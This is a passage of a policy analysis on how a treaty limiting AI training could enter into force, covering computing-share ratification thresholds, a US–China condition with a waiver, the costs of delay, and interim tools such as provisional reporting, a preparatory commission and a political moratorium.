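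Governments have agreed to far less than either text proposes. In 2024 the United States and China agreed to restrict AI's control over nuclear weapons, but Scher and colleagues judged that in mid-2025 neither was worried enough about superintelligence to accept a halt. They suggest smaller first steps, such as hotlines, confidential yearly disclosures about major AI systems and advance notice of large training runs.

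### The share that would require both powers

Drafters could avoid naming particular states by requiring ratification by states that together hold a certain share of the world's AI computing power. As with the emissions and shipping thresholds discussed earlier, a state could block the treaty alone if its share were larger than 100 percent minus the threshold.

Suppose that the United States has 75% of the world's computing power, China 15% and all other countries 10%. Pilz, Sanders and colleagues reported roughly these American and Chinese shares in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), although their data covered only a fraction of the world's machines and is now more than a year old. If the treaty copied the Paris Agreement's 55% threshold, the United States could meet it alone and China could not block it. To require both to join, the threshold would have to be above 85%, because all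 the countries other than China hold 85% together.

The threshold can also be too high. The United States and China together hold 90%, so a threshold above that would require other countries to ratify as well, and they could demand concessions in return. A threshold between 85% and 90% would require both powers to ratify, but no other country.

Let u be the American share, c the smaller Chinese share and r the share of all other countries. The threshold T makes the two powers necessary and sufficient when

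1 − c < T ≤ u + c

A suitable threshold exists only if China has more computing power than the combined total of all other countries except the United States.

| United States | China | All others | Threshold that requires both | Share the two hold | Can the two meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 15% | 10% | Above 85% | 90% | Yes, up to 90% |
| 60% | 25% | 15% | Above 75% | 85% | Yes, up to 85% |
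| 70% | 10% | 20% | Above 90% | 80% | No |

A modest error in China's share could therefore defeat the purpose of the formula, and the share is hard to measure. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100 chips into China. Negotiators would also have to decide whether a data centre counts towards the share of the country where it stands or the country whose company owns it. China would probably object to a separate entry for Taiwan.

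The MIRI draft's register of chip clusters would eventually provide better figures. But members would not have to submit it until after the agreement took effect, so it could not be used to decide whether the agreement should take effect. Negotiators would have to settle each country's share in advance, using company sales records and intelligence estimates. Governments might dispute those estimates, since a larger share could give a country a veto.

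Measuring states by computing power also leaves out the countries that make the equipment. Taiwan's TSMC produces about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and ASML, a Dutch company, is the only maker of the machines that print their finest patterns. Weighting states by their share of installed chips would give the Netherlands little weight, although an agreement controlling chip production would depend heavily on Dutch cooperation.

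### Four triggers in three situations

The table compares four possible triggers for an agreement that limits AI training. The third uses the first set of shares above and a threshold of 86%. The fourth requires the United States and China to ratify but lets any state waive that condition for itself, as the Treaty of Tlatelolco does. In the first two situations, every other state that the agreement needs is willing to ratify.

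| Trigger | The United States or China refuses | One of them ratifies four years late | A new state becomes capable of building advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any five ratifications | Starts without it | Starts on time without it | Starts whether or not the new state joins |
| The United States and China | Never starts | Starts four years late | Starts whether or not the new state joins |
| 86% of computing power | Never starts, unless updated shares remove the veto | Starts four years late, unless updated shares remove the veto | Depends on whether the shares are fixed or updated |
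| The United States and China, with a waiver | Starts among states that waive | Starts early among states that waive | Starts whether or not the new state joins |

#### One of them refuses

Under the five-state trigger, the agreement could bind the United States but not China, or the reverse. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. An American government that accepted this estimate would probably not ratify before China did, and China would have a similar reason to wait. The agreement could then take effect among countries that had no leading AI projects to stop, much as the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons took effect without any nuclear-armed state.

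Requiring both the United States and China to ratify before the agreement takes effect would protect each from being bound without the other, but a refusal by either would stop all other states from starting. A waiver clause would fix this by letting willing states set the requirement aside for themselves. If China refused, for example, those states could go ahead, and the United States could choose whether to join them or to ratify without a waiver and not be bound until China ratified too.

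Early members could put pressure on states that stayed out if they included the main chip suppliers. The MIRI draft sets a presumption against selling AI chips or chip-making equipment to countries outside the agreement. If the Netherlands joined early and applied that rule, a power that stayed out could lose access to ASML's newest machines. This would be a stronger penalty than the chemical trade ban that the US Senate weighed in 1997. But the suppliers would also lose their largest customers, and the United States and China could retaliate. The supplier governments might therefore refuse to use a waiver until at least one of the two powers had joined.

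#### One of them ratifies four years late

Open Skies took nearly ten years to enter into force, but the wait did it little damage, since aircraft and cameras were still useful for the same purpose afterwards. In AI, a fixed limit on training becomes weaker each year because researchers find ways to get the same capability from less computation. Scher and colleagues use a historical estimate that the computation needed falls by a factor of three a year. After four years it would have fallen by a factor of 81:

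10²⁴ ÷ 3⁴ ≈ 1.2 × 10²²

A model that needed 10²⁴ operations to train when governments signed the agreement would need only about 1.2 × 10²² by the time the agreement took effect. Sixteen H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored, would then take about nine days to train it, instead of about two years.

Governments could lower the limits before the agreement takes effect, but the inspectors' work would still be much harder. To keep the same margin of safety after a four-year delay, inspectors would have to monitor any machine with more than a fifth of an H100's computing power, which would include ordinary computers. The calculation assumes that progress continues at its historical rate. A delay would do more harm if progress were faster and less if it were slower.

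Delay would also increase the number of powerful models that people could lawfully keep using. The MIRI draft would let people keep running models trained before it takes effect and would restrict only further training. By mid-2025, companies had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ operations. A government that expected the agreement to start soon would have an incentive to let its companies finish larger models first. The drafters could remove that incentive by setting the cut-off at the date of signature, but inspectors would then have to establish when each model was trained.

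If the trigger named both powers, a four-year delay by either one would cause all these problems for everyone. The five-state trigger would start the agreement sooner, but the late power could keep training AI models during those four years. A waiver would have the same result unless the other power insisted on waiting. The waiver might still give the members four years to build an inspectorate and test its methods.

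An expiry date on the condition would put more pressure on the latecomer. If the requirement for both powers to ratify lapsed two years after signature and the agreement then started among the states that had ratified, the latecomer would know when the others would begin making decisions without it, as American senators knew in April 1997. But a power that had ratified expecting a joint start could find itself bound without its rival. To avoid that, it would have to withdraw its ratification before the deadline or refuse to ratify until its rival did. A waiver would bind a state early only if that state chose to be bound.

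#### A new capable state appears

An agreement between the United States and China may not be enough for long. Scher and colleagues expect that, without worldwide enforcement, the next closest country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Requiring only the two powers to join before the agreement takes effect would at least prevent that country from blocking its entry into force. Requiring "all states able to train advanced AI" to join could give each newcomer a veto, just as the phrase "all powers possessing nuclear weapons" in the Treaty of Tlatelolco came to cover India and Pakistan.

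If officials updated the figures used for the computing-share trigger, one state's growth could remove another state's veto. Suppose a new state adds computing power equal to 20% of the original world total, and nobody else adds any. The United States then has 62.5% of the new total, China 12.5%, the new state 16.7% and all others 8.3%. If the threshold stays at 86%, China loses its veto because the other countries together hold 87.5%. The new state gains a veto, since only 83.3% is held by everyone else. Fixed shares would avoid this, but they would give the new state no weight however much computing power it acquired.

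If the agreement had already started, the newcomer could still undermine it. To prevent this, MIRI proposes offering members chips and security, and threatening outsiders with sanctions and, as a last resort, military action. A member that thought these measures had failed could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. Leaving the Council of Europe's AI convention takes three months or a little more and carries no such requirement. When an agreement is harder to leave, a government will want to be more certain about who else is joining before it ratifies.

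### Should the treaty name the United States and China?

The best argument for naming the two powers is that neither could safely stop if the other carried on, because its rival would pull ahead. Each could therefore believe that the other would not stop alone. A list of two is also much less likely than the test ban treaty's list of 44 to accidentally keep a treaty from taking effect.

Even if the treaty did not require both the United States and China to ratify before it took effect, the US Senate or the Chinese government could still require the other country to ratify first. The two could then end up waiting for each other, as Britain and the United States did over the 1925 arms trade convention. If the treaty contained a single condition, both governments and the depositary would know exactly what had to happen before it took effect.

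The main argument against requiring the two powers to join is that either could then block the agreement for everyone else. Either could use this veto to obtain concessions on an unrelated issue, as Russia probably did over Kyoto, or could lose interest after a change of government. START II had only two signatories and still never entered into force. Other countries might also resent a text that confirmed the two powers' special status, especially if the same two controlled the Executive Council.

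The two powers could also protect themselves without a named-state condition by agreeing to deposit their ratifications on the same day, as the three depositaries of the Biological Weapons Convention did in 1975. If any five ratifications could bring the agreement into force, other countries could start whenever they liked, and neither power would have to join before the other. This would work if both governments had already obtained approval at home. It would be less reassuring to a legislature that had to vote months earlier and wanted a legal guarantee that its country would not be bound without the other power.

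The case for naming both countries is stronger for limits on AI training, because a halt by only one would not stop the race. But countries can begin reporting large data centres, agreeing on technical definitions and developing ways to monitor chips without giving up a lead, so requiring only a small number of them to join would be enough for those measures. Scher and colleagues expect separate agreements to cover different parts of their draft, which would let negotiators set a different condition for each part to take effect.

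A waiver would be worth adding to the training agreement, since a power that wants to wait for its rival could still do so. But the rest of the MIRI draft would also need changes. Countries that went ahead without the United States or China would need a council they could staff themselves and a rule for approving training runs without inspectors from an absent government.

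## What could restrain states between signing an AI agreement and its start?

The Chemical Weapons Convention entered into force 51 months after it opened for signature. An agreement limiting AI training might take as long, and the amount of AI hardware in the world would grow in the meantime. Josh You, in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, measures the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter. If it kept doubling every nine months, quarterly sales would rise about fiftyfold in 51 months:

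2^(51/9) ≈ 51

The table repeats the calculation for three shorter waits, and for growth at half the speed.

| Wait as long as that of | Months from opening to entry into force | Rise in quarterly sales, doubling every 9 months | Rise, doubling every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mine Ban Convention | 14 | 2.9 times | 1.7 times |
| High Seas Treaty | 27 | 8 times | 2.8 times |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 40 | 22 times | 4.7 times |
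| Chemical Weapons Convention | 51 | 51 times | 7.1 times |

The result also depends on what one measures. Emberson estimated in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total available capacity had grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, which would mean a 160-fold rise in 51 months. Li reports in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in one year, or about 58-fold over 51 months. Growth may also slow. Epoch AI puts growth at roughly sixfold in 2023 and 2.5-fold a year since. There are some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant. The agreement could also change the trend, because companies that expected limits might order fewer chips or hurry to buy more.

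If total capacity also doubled every nine months and nobody retired any chips, about 98% of the computing power in place when the agreement started would have been sold after governments signed it. A rule requiring the destination of every new chip to be recorded from the day of signature would therefore cover nearly all of that computing power. Inspectors would still have to find the older chips because, as Scher and colleagues argue, the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total.

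Better training methods would add to the problem by reducing the computation needed for a given capability. At the historical rate Scher and colleagues use, it would fall by a factor of about 107 in 51 months. If both trends held, a quarter's chips could then train more than 5,000 times as many models of that capability as at signature.

### Who gains by acting before the limits apply?

For existing models, the MIRI draft would restrict only further training, so a developer would want to finish both the main training and later refinements before the start date. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions, 100,000 H100 chips perform about 10²⁰ operations a second and would reach the draft's limit of 10²⁴ operations in under three hours. Epoch AI dates the first data centre of that size to September 2024 and counts 300,000 H100 equivalents at the largest site by June 2025. In 51 months, even the smaller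 site could perform more than 10,000 times as many operations as the draft would allow for one model.

Governments would have reasons to buy hardware early too. Once the agreement was in force, inspectors would track each new AI chip from the factory to a declared facility, so the months before would be the last chance to buy untracked chips. The Executive Council could also cap annual chip production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest expansion. A country that had bought heavily beforehand could keep its lead under such a cap. Imports of chip-making equipment would need the Council's consensus, even between members, so countries would have a reason to import it before the agreement took effect.

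Before the agreement starts, states probably have less incentive to hoard chips than to finish training models. Chips are useful for only a few years, and a buyer that complied with the agreement would have to put them in a monitored facility, where it could not use them for large training runs. A model trained before the start would remain lawful to use indefinitely. The main exception is a government that intends to hide its chips.

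A long wait might also look one-sided. According to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, 72% of the world's AI computing power has landed in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. If those shares held while the total rose fiftyfold, the absolute difference between the two countries would also rise fiftyfold. (Other countries' 18% is more than China's share, so on these figures no computing-share trigger could require both powers without also requiring others.)

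The test ban offers a mild precedent, since France and China both completed their test programmes in the months before it opened for signature.

Drafters could reduce the rush to train models before the agreement starts by setting the cut-off for existing models at the date of signature. A system for reporting training runs from that date would help inspectors establish when companies trained each model.

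### What the draft requires, and when

Members would have to register their chip clusters within 120 days of entry into force, then update the register at least every 90 days. An appendix by Scher and colleagues sets out a more gradual search, starting with the largest clusters.

| Time after entry into force | Clusters that authorities should be monitoring | Time the smallest of these would need to reach 10²⁴ operations |
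|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | Above 10,000 H100s | 1.2 days |
| Day 10 | Above 1,000 | 12 days |
| Day 100 | Above 100 | 117 days |
| Year 2 | Above 16 | 2 years |

The dates roughly match the training times, so inspectors would reach most clusters before their owners could complete a prohibited run. This reasoning fails if there is a long wait before the agreement starts, because even 16 chips could reach the limit twice in 51 months.

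The appendix is also more lenient than Article V, which it explains. Article V gives members 120 days to locate and consolidate all covered clusters. Under the appendix, owners would report all their covered clusters by day 100, but authorities would spend up to two years locating those with between 16 and 100 chips.

To meet the day 1 target, governments would have to prepare beforehand. Scher and colleagues expect them to already know where clusters above 1,000 H100s are, have facilities ready for relocated chips, and have trained staff and bought tamper-proof cameras. They suggest companies could install monitoring equipment early. None of the fifteen articles requires any of this, so a government that did nothing until the agreement took effect would not have broken it.

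The same authors also describe a path of six stages, which they call a hypothetical scenario and not a recommendation:

1. The United States and China issue a joint declaration on responsible AI, including a promise not to be the first to use AI for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start tracking chips and make limited declarations.
2. They set up secure channels between officials, exchange confidential yearly reports on their most consequential AI systems, and notify each other before major training runs.
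3. They negotiate binding limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
4. The agreement takes effect.
5. Governments and researchers work on the problems that make superintelligence dangerous.
6. The world builds superintelligence safely.

The path goes from negotiation (stage 3) to implementation (stage 4) with no period for ratification. MIRI's *Summary* suggests that a crisis or near miss could prompt governments to act quickly. That might shorten the wait, but it could also leave them with little of the groundwork from the first two stages.

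### Four tools, applied to one duty

Article IV of the draft would require a government to report every training run above 10²² operations before it starts, including runs by private companies. Reporting is a useful test because it is the lightest of the draft's main duties, and the later limits would be hard to check without it. But the threshold is low enough that a cluster of 16 H100s, about what a well-funded university laboratory has, would reach it in a week, and a cluster of 100,000 in less than two minutes. An interim system would probably have to start with a higher threshold to avoid too many reports on minor experiments.

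Scher and colleagues propose the reporting duty, but their articles contain no interim arrangements. The assessments below are inferences from how four tools worked in other treaties.

| Tool | What it would require on reporting | Private developers, without a new law | Who could end it, and how fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of signatories | Probably nothing | Not covered | Any signatory, on the day the depositary receives its letter |
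| Provisional application | Reports on all runs covered by the chosen articles | Covered only if the government can already demand the information | Any state, at once unless the text sets a notice period |
| Preparatory commission | Nothing, unless its members agree to report | Covered only if they volunteer | A member could stop cooperating at once, but the commission would continue |
| Political moratorium | Whatever leaders promise | Covered only if they volunteer or existing powers reach them | Any government, by announcement |

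#### The duty of signatories

A signatory must not defeat the agreement's object and purpose. One unreported training run would hardly do that, because the government could report it late and later reports would be as useful as before. Deliberately finishing enormous models just before the start date would be a stronger case of a breach, at least on the test of bad faith. Scattering chips across hidden sites would be too, because it could make the later register worthless.

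Signatories could make the duty more precise by issuing a joint statement when they sign that names acts that would defeat the agreement. The five nuclear-weapon states issued such a statement about nuclear tests in 2016, twenty years after the test ban opened for signature. A statement on an AI agreement could name training runs above a certain size, or hiding chips.

Even then, the duty would fall on governments. If a company kept training and its government failed to stop it, the government could argue that it had itself done nothing to defeat the agreement. A state that had ratified might also argue, after several years, that entry into force had been "unduly delayed". This would be easier to argue for AI than for most subjects, because a fixed training limit loses much of its value while states wait.

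#### Provisional application

Governments could agree to apply the reporting rule and the definitions it depends on from signature. Each would then have a binding duty to report, and a missed report would be a breach in itself. They would have to choose the provisions carefully, because if they applied all of Article IV before they had inspectors to approve training runs, no run above 10²² operations could lawfully begin.

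The alternative draft on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids that deadlock by treating a training run as approved if the new agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend the period. An interim body with few staff would then let most runs proceed, which suits a reporting system but is a flaw if the aim is to limit training.

Companies would also care who saw their reports. Under the MIRI draft, a report would include all the training code and data, although the agency's access to the data would be supervised. The agency would pass everything it received to the American and Chinese governments. The alternative draft would keep reports confidential unless the agency found a violation. For the interim period, a short notice giving the developer, place, date and expected number of operations would be easier to accept, and would still show whether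 anyone was rushing to train models before the agreement started.

A government that applied the rule provisionally would have to report on its companies' training runs even if it had no legal power to demand the information. The law granting that power may not pass until after ratification. Scher and colleagues note that the United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law making American companies comply until 1998. A clause limiting provisional application to what domestic law allows would keep the government from breaching the rule, but it could also exempt the private runs that other countries most want to know about.

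Before a legislature acts, companies could agree by contract to tell their government about large runs, and the government could pass the notices on. Scher and colleagues list confidential information sharing between AI companies and officials among the steps governments could take today, though they do not link it to provisional application.

The default rule on ending provisional application would be a serious weakness. Iran gave at most eight days' warning before it stopped applying its Additional Protocol, and a developer that wanted to hide a large training run could easily wait that long. If the MIRI draft's 12-month notice period for withdrawal also applied to provisional reporting, the developer would have to disclose the run or postpone it for a year.

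#### A preparatory commission

The signatories could create a commission by resolution on the day they sign. It could design reporting forms, train inspectors and receive voluntary notices of training runs, but it could not require anyone to report one. It could also sign agreements with companies willing to open a data centre for trials.

An AI commission could observe less from a distance than the test ban's commission can. Scher and colleagues think satellites can find sites with more than 10,000 H100s from their size, power lines and heat. This would help show where large training runs were possible, but satellite images cannot show whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one. The commission would need access to the sites to find out. In this respect it would be more like the chemical weapons commission, which prepared inspections but could not begin them.

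A wait of several years would at least give a commission time for technical work. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that secure monitoring devices built into chips would take two to five years to develop, and they know of no significant progress since then. The commission could also test whether slower cables between chips reliably prevent training, which needs much faster connections than running a finished model does. If both methods worked, inspectors might need less access to buildings and company secrets, and governments might find the agreement easier to ratify.

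#### A political moratorium

Leaders could promise not to allow training runs above a certain size until the agreement took effect. Of the four tools, only this one is likely to stop large runs directly from the day of signature. The promise would need no ratification and could restrict as much as the governments wished. The United States and the Soviet Union observed the limits of SALT II in this way for years.

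A president's promise would not by itself bind companies. The government could decline to fund large training runs and ask companies to stop theirs, but a company that refused might break no law. Each company would also worry that its competitors were secretly continuing, so a moratorium would depend on some form of reporting. Without reporting, governments could soon have the kind of dispute that the United States and the Soviet Union had over the size of nuclear tests.

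If a state decided to stop observing the draft's limits before the agreement started, other states would have little warning before it exceeded them. After President Reagan abandoned the SALT limits, the United States took about six months to exceed one. An AI developer with its chips already in place could exceed the draft's training limit the same day its government announced the decision.

### Would interim arrangements reduce the pressure to ratify?

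Governments might settle for the interim arrangements. If the United States and China already received notice of each other's training runs, each would have some of the reassurance the agreement was meant to provide, without accepting foreign inspectors or a permanent limit. A senator who disliked the agreement could say that the interim arrangements were working. The GATT applied provisionally for 48 years, and the test ban treaty's commission has been preparing for entry into force since 1996.

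The objection is stronger against a moratorium than against reporting. A moratorium that held would provide much of what the agreement promised, so the agreement's supporters would find it harder to explain why a legislature should vote for the rest. Notices of training runs only provide information. A government that feared its rival's next model would learn that training was about to start but would still need the agreement to prevent it. Reports of very large runs might even increase the pressure to ratify.

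There is also little evidence that withholding interim arrangements speeds up ratification. The Chemical Weapons Convention had a preparatory commission throughout the 51 months between its signing and its entry into force, and the United States still ratified it before it took effect. For AI, withholding interim arrangements to keep pressure on states would have a serious drawback, because companies could install most of the world's computing power before anyone had a duty to record where it went.

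Drafters can still make it less comfortable for signatories to delay ratification. They could let provisional reporting expire after two years unless every participant renewed it, much as the members of the CFE treaty set themselves a 120-day limit. But a government that wanted to train AI in secret could then end the reporting by refusing to renew it. It would be safer to continue the reporting and reserve other benefits for states that ratify. For example, the MIRI draft includes a presumption against selling AI chips to outsiders. Starting on a fixed date after signature, supplier countries could apply it to signatories that had not ratified, which would still receive reports but lose access to new chips. The suppliers would have to agree to this, and the reasons that make them hesitate to use a waiver might also keep them from agreeing until the United States or China had ratified.
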